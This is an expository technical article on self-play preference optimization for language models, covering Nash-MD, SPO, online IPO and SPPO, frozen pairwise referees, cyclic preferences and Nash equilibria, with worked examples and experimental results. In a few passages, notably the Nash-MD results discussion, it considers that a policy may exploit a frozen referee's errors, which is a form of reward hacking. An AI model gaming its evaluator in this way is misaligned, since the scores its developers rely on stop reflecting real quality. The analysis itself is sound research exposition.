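# Fixed preference models as referees in self-play preference optimization of language models

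## The preference game and its fixed referee

Self-play preference optimization is a family of methods for fine-tuning large language models. A language model answers the same prompt several times, a second model compares the answers in pairs, and training raises the probability of the answers that won. The updated model then answers again, and the process repeats while the second model stays fixed. Most of the methods date from 2023 and 2024, including Nash-MD, SPO, SPPO and Direct Nash Optimization. They differ in how they turn comparisons into weight updates, but all treat training as a game between two players.

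The *policy* is the model being trained. It is written $\pi(y \mid x)$ and defines a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The *referee* is the model that compares responses. A referee is *frozen*, or fixed, when its weights and instructions stay the same through every round.

### From comparisons to scores

The preference game grew out of dissatisfaction with one assumption in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train a language model on human judgments. In RLHF, people first read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano et al., 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. A response that drafts a polite apology with a new deadline is preferred to one that recommends just saying you were busy.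 Developers use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, a network that gives each individual response a number $r(x,y)$. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), then trains the language model, called the policy, to favor responses with high numbers.

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the numbers to the comparisons. It assumes that each response has one score and that only the difference between two scores matters:

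$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give each response a chance of one half. A lead of $\ln 4$, about 1.39, gives the leader 0.8.

Pure maximization of the learned score would push the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is usually the model as it stood before this stage:

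$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes it. The best policy under this objective has a closed form, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one.

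Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, exploits that closed form to save machinery. PPO keeps four models in memory (policy, reference, reward and value model), as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, point out. DPO solves the closed form for the reward instead, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The sum $Z(x)$ runs over all possible responses and nobody can compute it, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt and drops out of the difference. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula leaves a loss that contains only the policy and the reference, for a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$:

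$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

DPO removes the reward model but keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption. In its original form, it also learns from a fixed set of pairs. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a small example with three possible responses and a single comparison, $y_1$ over $y_2$. Any policy that gives $y_2$ probability zero minimizes the loss, even one that moves most of its probability to $y_3$, which never appears in the data. One remedy is iterative DPO, which repeatedly samples new responses from the current policy, ranks them, and trains on them. Much of the later self-play work follows this procedure.

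### Preferences that no score reproduces

A *general preference function* takes a prompt $x$ and two responses, $y$ and $y'$, and returns a number $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ between 0 and 1, without requiring a score for each response. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) interpret this number as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$. The function must only satisfy $P(y \succ y' \mid x) = 1 - P(y' \succ y \mid x)$, which implies that a response has probability 1/2 of being preferred to itself. Every Bradley-Terry model is a general preference function, but the converse is false, as an example with three responses shows.

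Suppose a referee assigns probability 0.8 to $a$ beating $b$, to $b$ beating $c$, and to $c$ beating $a$. Each row below gives one response's probability of beating each of the three possible opponents.

| | against a | against b | against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **b** | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **c** | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Bradley-Terry scores would have to satisfy $r(a) - r(b) = \ln 4$, $r(b) - r(c) = \ln 4$ and $r(c) - r(a) = \ln 4$. The left sides add up to zero and the right sides to about 4.16, so no scores satisfy all three. Replacing the logistic function with another increasing one doesn't help, since the scores would still need $r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a)$.

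The scores a reward model learns from this referee then depend on which pairs are in its data. With equal numbers of all three pairs, the best-fitting scores are all equal and the model predicts a tie for every pair. If the data contain only $a$ against $b$ and $b$ against $c$, the model fits both exactly but predicts that $a$ beats $c$ with probability 16/17, or 0.94, where the referee returns 0.2. Munos and colleagues argue more generally that a score implicitly compares a response with the others in the training data, so it shifts when those responses do, whereas a pairwise model takes both responses as input.

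How often preferences are cyclic is less settled than the motivation sections of these papers tend to suggest. For individuals, the usual citation is Tversky's 1969 work on inconsistent choices. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024; the SPPO paper) and *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024; the SPO paper) both rely on it. Munos and colleagues treat the question as a longstanding subject of research and don't base their argument on it.

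Pooling people's preferences can produce a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, one person ranks $y_3$ above $y_1$ above $y_2$, another ranks $y_2$ above $y_3$ above $y_1$, and a third ranks $y_1$ above $y_2$ above $y_3$. Two of the three prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, two prefer $y_2$ to $y_3$, and two prefer $y_3$ to $y_1$. This is Condorcet's paradox, known since the eighteenth century.

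A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps in a cycle, so pooled rankings cannot push all three probabilities above 2/3 at once. The 0.8 cycle in the table exceeds that limit, so it requires either raters who are individually inconsistent or a referee whose errors happen to form such a cycle. Nothing in the training of a pairwise network rules out such errors.

However, a summary of 37 empirical election studies from 1955 to 2009, cited by Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, found that Condorcet's paradox is possible but probably not widespread. Elections have few candidates, though. In simulations that Brandl and colleagues also cite, with 15 voters and a standard spatial model of opinion, some option beat all the others 98% of the time when there were three options and 59% of the time when there were fifty. An open-ended prompt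 has far more than fifty possible responses, so the election studies are only weak evidence that cycles are rare among responses. Wu and colleagues add that in experiments by Munos and colleagues, pairwise models predicted preferences more accurately than Bradley-Terry models. That is a reason to use a pairwise referee but weak evidence of cycles, because a network that sees both responses side by side may simply have an easier task. The mathematical case against a single score is solid, but there is less empirical evidence that using one loses much.

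### The game and its equilibrium

If no response beats all the others, "train the policy to give the best response" has no clear meaning. The game supplies a replacement. Two policies answer the same prompt, and each receives as its payoff the probability that the referee puts its response ahead. Averaging over prompts and over both policies' responses gives the win rate $P(\pi \succ \pi')$. The two payoffs always add up to one, which makes the game constant-sum. The goal is the policy with the best worst case:

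$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

When both players use such a policy, they are in a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither gains by switching to another policy. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that one exists. Because the players are interchangeable, the equilibrium payoff is exactly one half, which *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) restates for elections. Therefore, no other policy beats $\pi^*$ more than half the time.

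In the three-response cycle, the equilibrium policy gives each response a probability of one third. If a policy gives the responses probabilities $p_a$, $p_b$ and $p_c$, then $a$ wins against it at a rate of $0.5 + 0.3(p_b - p_c)$, $b$ at $0.5 + 0.3(p_c - p_a)$, and $c$ at $0.5 + 0.3(p_a - p_b)$. These rates average 0.5, so unless all three equal 0.5, at least one response beats the policy more than half the time. All three equal 0.5 only when $p_a = p_b = p_c$.

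The *duality gap* measures how far a policy is from this point. It is the best win rate any opponent gets against the policy minus the worst win rate the policy gets against any opponent. A policy that always answers $a$ loses to $c$ with probability 0.8, so its gap is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. A policy that splits evenly between $a$ and $b$ does worst against $a$, which wins with probability 0.65, so its gap is 0.3. The gap is never negative and reaches zero only at an equilibrium, as *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) notes. Some papers, including *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), instead report one half minus the worst win rate, which is half the duality gap in the unregularized game.

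Kreweras (1965) and Fishburn (1984) described the solution as a rule for elections in which a lottery picks the winner. Voting theorists call it a maximal lottery or a minimax winner. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) brought it into machine learning in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* as the *von Neumann winner*, a randomized policy that beats or ties every other policy. The usual target was the Condorcet winner, which beats every rival outright, but they considered its existence a strong and often unrealistic assumption. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues (2023) with the first version for learning from human feedback.

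Voting theory also gives a reason to prefer this rule to other ways of resolving a cycle. Brandl and colleagues proved that maximal lotteries are the only rule for choosing by lottery that meets two consistency conditions. If two groups of voters would each accept the same lottery, the merged group must accept it too, and adding near-copies of one option must not change the probability of the others. The condition on copies matters for language models because they readily produce paraphrases. If the cycle also includes a response $b'$ that ties with $b$ and has the same record against $a$ and $c$, the average win rate against the other responses is 0.6 for $a$, 0.5 for $b$ and $b'$, and 0.4 for $c$. A Bradley-Terry fit to equal numbers of every pair would then rank $a$ first, only because $b$ appears twice. In equilibrium, $a$ and $c$ still each have probability one third, and $b$ and $b'$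 share the remaining third.

Munos and colleagues argue for mixed policies with an example of people with conflicting preferences. Three groups of almost equal size each have one firm preference and are otherwise indifferent. The first prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, the second $y_1$ to $y_3$, and the third $y_3$ to $y_2$. If the first group is slightly smaller than the others, a reward model scores $y_1$ a little higher, so the reward-maximizing policy always answers $y_1$. If it is slightly larger, the policy always answers $y_2$. The equilibrium policy gives each answer a probability near one third, and these probabilities change smoothly with the group sizes.

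Swamy and colleagues note that when a score does exist, the minimax winner coincides with the reward-maximizing policy, so nothing is lost. But the guarantee is always relative to other policies, and a policy that no rival beats may still give poor answers if the referee's comparisons track the wrong thing.

KL regularization carries over to the game, with a penalty for each player:

$$P_\beta(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

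The penalties make the equilibrium unique. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it with the quantal response equilibrium of economics, in which players are more likely to choose better options but don't always choose them. The equilibrium has the same form as the RLHF optimum, with the win rate against the equilibrium policy itself in place of the reward: $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi^* \mid x)/\beta}$.

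In the cycle, a reference policy that gives each response probability one third leaves the equilibrium unchanged. Any other reference shifts the equilibrium away from one third each, and then, by the calculation above, some response beats it more than half the time. The regularized equilibrium thus trades off winning against staying close to the reference, and a theorem about it does not automatically hold for the unregularized equilibrium, or vice versa.

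### The training loop and what is frozen in it

In each round of training, the current policy generates $K$ responses to each prompt in a batch. The referee compares the responses to each prompt in pairs, which takes on the order of $K^2$ comparisons per prompt if it compares every pair. Each response's average result estimates its win rate against the current policy. An update then raises the probability of responses with high win rates and lowers that of the others, and the new policy generates the responses for the next round. The algorithms differ mainly in this update. The opponent is always the policy itself or a close variant, such as a mixture of the policy with its starting point.

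The referee stays fixed throughout training, but the reference policy may change. Nash-MD keeps the initial model as its anchor, while SPPO measures each update against the policy from the previous round. Everything else changes, including the reward for a given response. For example, if a policy answers $a$ with probability 0.6 and $b$ and $c$ with probability 0.2 each, the win rates against this policy are 0.5 for $a$, 0.38 for $b$ and 0.62 for $c$, so the update favours $c$. Once $c$ has become common, $b$ has the highest win rate, even though the referee's table is unchanged.

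Any human judgment enters before self-play begins. In Zeng and colleagues' procedure, developers first fit the preference model to human comparisons by maximum likelihood, then look for the equilibrium of the fitted model. The policy therefore approaches the equilibrium of the referee's preferences, which matches that of human preferences only as far as the two sets of preferences agree. Munos and colleagues expect a pairwise model to be largely insensitive to which responses it was trained on, but their argument concerns the ideal solution with unlimited data. A real referee is trained on a limited set of pairs, so its predictions may become unreliable as the policy drifts towards unfamiliar responses, which would allow the policy to exploit the referee's errors.

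Frozen referees vary considerably in size. The smallest in common use is PairRM, a trained pairwise model with 0.4 billion parameters, which Wu and colleagues used to train policies of 7 and 8 billion parameters. It is roughly a twentieth of the policy's size, so the many comparisons take little compute.

Developers can also build a larger trained referee from a general language model. Munos and colleagues describe prompting the model to choose between two answers, then refining it by supervised learning on human comparisons. Such a referee takes more compute per comparison but draws on the knowledge of a full language model.

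A prompted commercial model can serve as the referee without further training. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 this way in *Direct Nash Optimization*. The prompt is then part of the referee, because changing its wording can change the verdicts. Outsiders cannot inspect the model's weights, and the referee stays fixed only while the provider keeps serving the same version.

Some self-play methods have no fixed referee. SPIN has no referee because it always counts the human-written response as the winner. In Self-Rewarding Language Models (Yuan et al., 2024), the policy ranks its own responses and trains on the rankings with iterative DPO. Because the policy is also the judge, updating it changes the win probabilities from round to round. There is therefore no single game whose equilibrium the training could approach, and results that assume a fixed preference function do not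 apply to this method.

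## The first algorithms: Nash-MD and self-play with one policy

Game theorists have long had ways to approximate the equilibrium of a constant-sum game, but the standard ones take a lot of memory and computation when applied to language models. In fictitious play, which dates from 1951, each player responds to the average of all its opponent's past strategies, so a developer would have to store every earlier version of the policy and sample from all of them. Training two policies against each other takes more memory than training one and is often unstable with neural networks. Munos et al. and Swamy et al., working at the same time, each found a less demanding procedure that trains only one policy.

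### Nash-MD: playing against a mixture

Nash-MD approximates the equilibrium of the KL-regularized game, in which $\beta$ sets each player's penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Munos and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. The referee may be more accurate on responses from the reference policy, since the referee's training data may have come from that policy. Developers may also want to stay close to a model they know to be safe.

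"MD" stands for mirror descent, which here means adjusting a distribution by multiplying its probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one. For a single prompt, a round with step size $\eta$ runs as follows:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference: $\tilde\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}$. This is a geometric mixture, because it multiplies powers of the two probabilities instead of averaging them.
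2. Find each response's win rate against the mixture, $P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)$.
3. Reweight the mixture by these win rates: $\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)}$.

Suppose $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $a$, each with probability 0.8, and the reference gives each response probability one third, with $\eta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$. If the current policy gives $a$ probability 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, the mixture gives them 0.464, 0.268 and 0.268. Against this mixture, $a$ wins at a rate of 0.500, $b$ at 0.441 and $c$ at 0.559. After reweighting, the new policy's probabilities are 0.464, 0.252 and 0.284. Most of the movement towards the equilibrium of one third each comes from the mixing, while the comparisons make $c$ gain more than $b$.

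Ordinary mirror descent on the same game also starts each step from the mixture, but it measures win rates against the current policy. Such methods can cycle around the equilibrium, so that only the average of all the policies converges. Nash-MD instead measures win rates against the mixture. In the regularized game, the equilibrium policy never loses to the mixture, and Munos and colleagues use this fact to prove that the final policy itself converges. Using the mixture requires no additional model, because it combines the current policy and the reference, both of which the KL penalty already requires.

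### From a table of responses to a language model

Step 1 is easy with three responses but infeasible with a language model, because rescaling requires a sum over every possible response. Choosing one of the two models at random for each response would not help either, since that gives an ordinary average. Munos and colleagues therefore mix the models one token at a time. Both models read the prompt and the tokens so far, and the next token comes from

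$$\log \tilde\pi(y_n \mid x, y_{<n}) = (1-\lambda) \log \pi(y_n \mid x, y_{<n}) + \lambda \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_n \mid x, y_{<n}) + C$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on the reference and $C$ rescales the probabilities for that token.

The result only approximates the mixture in step 1. Suppose both models start with either of two words, each with probability one half. After the first word, the policy assigns two possible endings probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference assigns them 0.1 and 0.9. After the second word, both models always produce the same ending. With $\lambda = 1/2$, the exact mixture starts with the first word 37.5% of the time, because it gives less weight to responses whose probabilities differ between the models. The token-by-token version starts with it 50% of the time, because it rescales the probabilities at every token, so later differences don't affect the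 first word's probability. Munos and colleagues acknowledge the difference between the two mixtures but leave its analysis to future work.

The neural-network version, Nash-MD-PG, also replaces the exact reweighting with a policy gradient. The policy generates $y$, the token-by-token mixture generates $y'$, and the policy's weights move in the direction

$$\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \left( P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right)$$

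If the referee gives $y$ a probability of 0.8, the bracket equals 0.3 before the penalty, so the update makes $y$ more likely, whereas a probability of 0.2 would make it less likely. Subtracting one half reduces the noise in the gradient estimate without changing its average. The developer now sets $\lambda$ independently of $\eta$ and $\beta$. At $\lambda = 0$ the policy plays against itself, and at $\lambda = 1$ it learns a best response to the fixed reference.

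A variant called Nash-EMA-PG uses an opponent whose weights are a running average of the policy's past weights. Averaging weights only roughly approximates a mixture of past policies, because networks are nonlinear.

### The case for a pairwise referee

Munos and colleagues also argue that pairwise comparison matters even when preferences contain no cycle. If a score explains every preference, an unrestricted policy that maximizes the score also wins the preference game. If the policy is restricted, the one with the highest expected score may lose to another. In their example, three responses have Bradley-Terry scores of 0, $\ln 9$ and $\ln 2$, and the policy must give the first response twice the probability of the second. The policy with the highest expected score, about 0.73, chooses the first response two thirds of the time and the second one third. Always choosing the third response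 scores 0.69, yet it beats that policy in 50 of 99 comparisons. The margin is tiny, but a KL penalty is a softer restriction of the same kind, so reward maximization and the preference game can have different solutions even when the scores are perfect.

Munos and colleagues prove that the best Bradley-Terry fit reproduces each response's average win rate against the training distribution. So unless the preferences have Bradley-Terry form, developers would have to refit the reward model after each round of new responses, whereas they could keep a pairwise model and add new comparisons to it. This is another argument for reusing a referee, but it doesn't show that a referee stays accurate without new data.

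On held-out human comparisons of summaries, a pairwise model with 3 billion parameters was only slightly more accurate than a reward model of the same size, with a peak accuracy of about 0.78 against 0.76. Larger pairwise models were more accurate, but going from 3 to 11 billion parameters added little.

### Nash-MD on summaries

For the main experiment, Munos and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter referee on 92,820 human comparisons of summaries from TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts. They then froze it and trained policies of 770 million parameters against it for 10,000 steps, with $\beta = 0.008$. Every policy started from the same supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, which was also the reference. An RLHF baseline instead maximized the score of a separate 3-billion-parameter reward model. In place of human judges, PaLM 2 Large, a much larger Google model, compared 2,000 pairs of summaries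 for each pair of policies.

According to this judge, every trained policy beat the SFT model at least 94% of the time. Results against the RLHF baseline varied with $\lambda$, and the referee and the judge often disagreed about them:

| Weight $\lambda$ on the reference | Win rate over RLHF, frozen referee | Win rate over RLHF, PaLM 2 judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 0.741 | 0.489 |
| 0.125 | 0.769 | 0.598 |
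| 0.25 | 0.752 | 0.519 |
| 0.375 | 0.744 | 0.561 |
| 0.5 | 0.661 | 0.501 |
| 0.625 | 0.450 | 0.436 |
| 0.75 | 0.340 | 0.284 |
| 1 (best response) | 0.167 | 0.148 |

The sampling error is at most about 0.03 for the referee and 0.02 for the judge. A little mixing helped, and the policy with $\lambda = 0.125$ also beat plain self-play 59% of the time under the judge. Munos and colleagues do not claim that Nash-MD is better than RLHF, because the two used different learned models and all the game-based methods shared one set of hyperparameters.

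The gap between the columns matters more for the question of a frozen referee. Self-play won about three quarters of its comparisons with RLHF under the referee it had trained against, but only about half under an outside judge. Exploiting the referee would produce this pattern, but so could a difference in training. The RLHF policy had trained against a different model, and policies trained on the referee's preferences would naturally do better under that referee. The two columns also don't measure exactly the same thing, because the referee's figures are regularized preferences, which include the KL terms.

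The best-response policy shows that training was far from complete. It was trained only to beat the SFT model, so at its optimum no other policy could have a higher regularized win rate against that model. But its win rate under the referee was 0.933, below the 0.986 of the policy with $\lambda = 0.125$. A fixed, weak opponent probably provides little signal once the policy wins nearly every comparison.

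### SPO: one policy on both sides

Swamy and colleagues showed that one of the players in the two-player method is redundant. Their algorithm, SPO, rescales the preference to $A(y, y') = 2P(y \succ y') - 1$, so a guaranteed win counts as $+1$, a tie as $0$ and a guaranteed loss as $-1$. Swapping the responses reverses the sign, so $A(y, y') = -A(y', y)$. This property is called antisymmetry.

A no-regret algorithm is one whose average payoff approaches that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. When both players use such an algorithm, their average strategies approach an equilibrium, which is a classical result. Suppose both use the same no-regret algorithm and start from the same policy $\pi_1$. If the first player switches to another policy $\sigma$, its payoff is $A(\sigma, \pi_1)$. If the second player makes the same switch instead, its payoff is $-A(\pi_1, \sigma)$, which equals $A(\sigma,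 \pi_1)$ by antisymmetry. The players therefore face identical payoffs, make identical updates and arrive at the same $\pi_2$, and the same reasoning applies in every later round. If the algorithm makes random choices, both players can use the same random numbers. The second player is always a copy of the first, so it doesn't need to be trained separately.

Self-play then becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with a moving reward:

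$$r_t(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_t}\, A(y, y')$$

A response's reward is its win rate against the policy's own samples, on the rescaled range, so a response that beats three quarters of them gets 0.5. In the practical version, the program compares each new sample with a queue of 10 to 100 recent ones, passes the average result to a standard algorithm such as PPO, and replaces the oldest sample in the queue with the new one. The queue doesn't work for language models because responses to different prompts aren't comparable, so a language model has to generate several responses to each prompt instead.

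For language models, SPO's theoretical update is $\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)}$, which is step 3 of Nash-MD with the current policy in place of the mixture. Swamy and colleagues did not test this update. SPPO (Wu et al.) and Direct Nash Optimization (Rosset et al.) later applied this kind of self-play to language models.

Using the average win rate as the reward discards some information. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) object in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* that a response some people love and others strongly dislike can have the same average win rate as one that nearly everyone finds acceptable. Their criticism also applies to Nash-MD and its successors, since they all optimize an expected win rate.

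### What SPO did with cyclic preferences

No SPO experiment used a language model or a trained referee. The experiments compared samples using hand-written rules that the training program could query at any time. The baseline was a Bradley-Terry reward model that kept learning from new comparisons throughout training.

In the simplest test, Swamy and colleagues pooled the preferences of three groups in varying proportions. Each group ranked three options consistently, but the pooled preferences formed a cycle. The problem was small enough that they could calculate the equilibrium exactly. SPO came very close to it across the proportions, while the policy trained on the reward model usually settled on a single option.

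Another test used Ant-v3, a simulated four-legged robot walking on a flat surface. The rule compared only the robot's final positions. It divided the plane into 45-degree slices, and each position lost to positions in the slice ahead of it. Within a slice, positions farther from the center won. No direction is best under this rule, and by symmetry the equilibrium spreads the robot's final positions evenly over the slices, at some distance from the center. During training, the robot repeatedly swept out full circles. Together, the policies covered the slices as the equilibrium requires, but each one favored some directions and would lose to a policy slightly ahead of it. This circling, which Nash-MD's mixture is meant to prevent, matters in practice because developers normally deploy one policy, not the average of a training run.

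SPO matched or outperformed the reward model on control tasks where a true score determined the preferences. When random errors reversed some of the comparisons, SPO did about as well on some tasks and noticeably worse on others, probably because a learned reward model averages out noise. SPO did better than the reward model on a task that rewarded the robot for most of an episode but limited its reward in the last quarter, a condition that a score for individual moments cannot express.

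In the reward-model baseline, performance consistently declined when Swamy and colleagues froze the reward model partway through training. That result comes from scalar scores in robot control, so it may not apply to pairwise referees of text. The hand-written rules were correct by definition, so SPO's success with them doesn't show how well it would work with a learned referee that makes mistakes.

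### Online IPO and IPO-MD

Soon afterwards, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, found that a method from outside game theory leads to the same equilibrium. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) resembles DPO but uses a squared loss:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left( h(y_w, y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta} \right)^2, \qquad h(y, y') = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)}{\pi(y' \mid x)\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

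The gap $h$ measures how far the policy has raised $y$ relative to $y'$, compared with the reference. DPO's loss on a pair keeps falling as the gap widens, whereas IPO's is smallest at a finite gap. If the referee prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $p$, then $y$ wins a fraction $p$ of the draws, and the average IPO loss is smallest at $h = (p - \tfrac{1}{2})/\beta$. With $p = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the gap is 3, so the policy's odds of $y$ over $y'$ are about 20 times the reference's.

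In a cycle, no policy can reach all of these target gaps, because the gaps around a cycle must add up to zero. The squared loss gives a compromise that depends on each response's average win rate. If a distribution $\mu$ generated the training pairs, the best policy is $\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \mu)/\beta}$. Online IPO replaces the fixed data with pairs that the current policy generates and a trained preference model labels. Replacing $\mu$ with the policy turns the formula into the equilibrium condition of the KL-regularized game. Training can settle only where that condition holds. Calandriello and colleagues also prove that online IPO's average gradient points in the same direction as that of self-play (Nash-MD-PG with $\lambda = 0$). However, each online IPO update adjusts the probabilities of both responses, which can make the gradient less noisy.

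Reaching the equilibrium requires the right loss as well as fresh pairs. With two possible responses and $p = 0.8$, the equilibrium has $\beta h = 0.3$, but online DPO settles at $\beta h = \ln 4$, about 1.39, because its loss fits a Bradley-Terry model. Calandriello and colleagues show that with two responses the methods agree only when $p = 1/2$.

IPO-MD adds Nash-MD's mixture to online IPO. Nash-MD-PG samples one response from the policy and one from the mixture, then updates the policy only on its own response. IPO-MD samples both responses from the mixture and updates the policy on both. For the same $\lambda$, the two methods have the same stationary point but follow different gradients towards it. At that point, the mixture of policy and reference is the equilibrium of a game with the penalty raised from $\beta$ to $\beta/(1-\lambda)$. With either method, a policy trained with a constant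 $\lambda$ above zero is therefore generally not the equilibrium of the original game. Munos and colleagues suggest reducing $\lambda$ to zero during training to stay closer to the theory.

Calandriello and colleagues again trained a 3-billion-parameter referee once on the Reddit comparisons, froze it, and used it to train 770-million-parameter policies. These policies summarized news articles from the XSum dataset, so the referee compared a different kind of text from what it was trained on. PaLM 2 was again the judge. Online IPO beat a standard reinforcement learning baseline 79% of the time, IPO-MD 78%, and Nash-MD-PG and online DPO 73% each. Online IPO also beat Nash-MD-PG directly in 62% of comparisons. It beat IPO-MD in 51.5%, which was within the variation between training runs, so mixing in the reference brought no measurable benefit here.

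The baseline was at a disadvantage because Calandriello and colleagues tuned the other methods, and chose their best checkpoints, by how well they did against it. They also interpret the results as a sign that online IPO and IPO-MD came closer to a Nash equilibrium than the other methods. This claim is stronger than the comparisons support. An equilibrium policy must hold up against every possible opponent under the referee that defined the game, but this test used only five other trained policies and a different judge.

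## SPPO: fitting probabilities to win rates

Swamy and colleagues derived a self-play update for language models but did not test it. SPPO (Self-Play Preference Optimization), which Wu and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025, turns the same update into a regression problem. It calculates how much each sampled response's probability should change, then trains the network to match that change by minimizing the squared error.

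### From the exponential update to a squared loss

With its normalizing sum $Z(x)$ written out, the update is:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)}$$

Game theorists call this rule multiplicative weights. The step size $\eta$ sets how sharply it favors winners. Taking logarithms gives the change that each response should undergo:

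$$\log \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} = \eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \log Z(x)$$

Wu and colleagues use the right-hand side as a regression target. They sample responses from $\pi_t$ and fit the policy $\pi$ by minimizing the average squared difference between $\log(\pi/\pi_t)$ and the target. An exact fit for every response would reproduce the update.

The referee's comparisons give an estimate of the win rate, which leaves $Z(x)$. A developer could estimate it from further samples, at the price of more comparisons, but Wu and colleagues replace $\log Z(x)$ with the constant $\eta/2$. With $\hat P$ for the estimated win rate, the loss becomes

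$$\ell_{\mathrm{SPPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\left( \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \eta\left(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) \right)^2$$

If a response wins more than half its comparisons, its probability should rise. If it wins less than half, its probability should fall, and if it wins exactly half, its probability should stay the same.

### One step on the three-response cycle

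In the 0.8 cycle, if $\eta = 1$ and the current policy gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then $Z$ is about 1.652 and $\log Z$ is about 0.502, very close to the constant 0.5.

| | Current probability | Win rate | Exact log change | Target with $\eta/2$ | New probability (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.028 | 0.03 | 0.514 |
| **b** | 0.3 | 0.41 | −0.092 | −0.09 | 0.274 |
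| **c** | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.058 | 0.06 | 0.212 |

No policy can meet the targets in the fifth column exactly, because the resulting probabilities would sum to 1.0018. The error hardly matters at this step size.

The step also makes the policy slightly easier to beat. Response $c$ won 56% of the time against the old policy and wins 57.2% against the new one, so the duality gap rises from 0.12 to about 0.144, even with an exact update and a perfect referee. Swamy and colleagues saw the same circling in their simulated robot, and it's why the convergence theorem for SPPO concerns the average of all the policies and not the final one.

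### When is η/2 a good constant?

Wu and colleagues justify the constant by assuming that a single fair coin flip fixes the winner between any two responses. As the number of responses grows, each one ends up winning about half its comparisons, and $\log Z$ approaches $\eta/2$. They also consider the opposite case, a strict ranking in which the better response always wins. Then $\log Z$ approaches $\log((e^\eta - 1)/\eta)$, which is about 0.54 for $\eta = 1$ but about 993 for $\eta = 1000$, the value they used in their experiments. They chose $\eta/2$ because intransitive preferences had motivated the method, and they suggest that developers could tune the constant.

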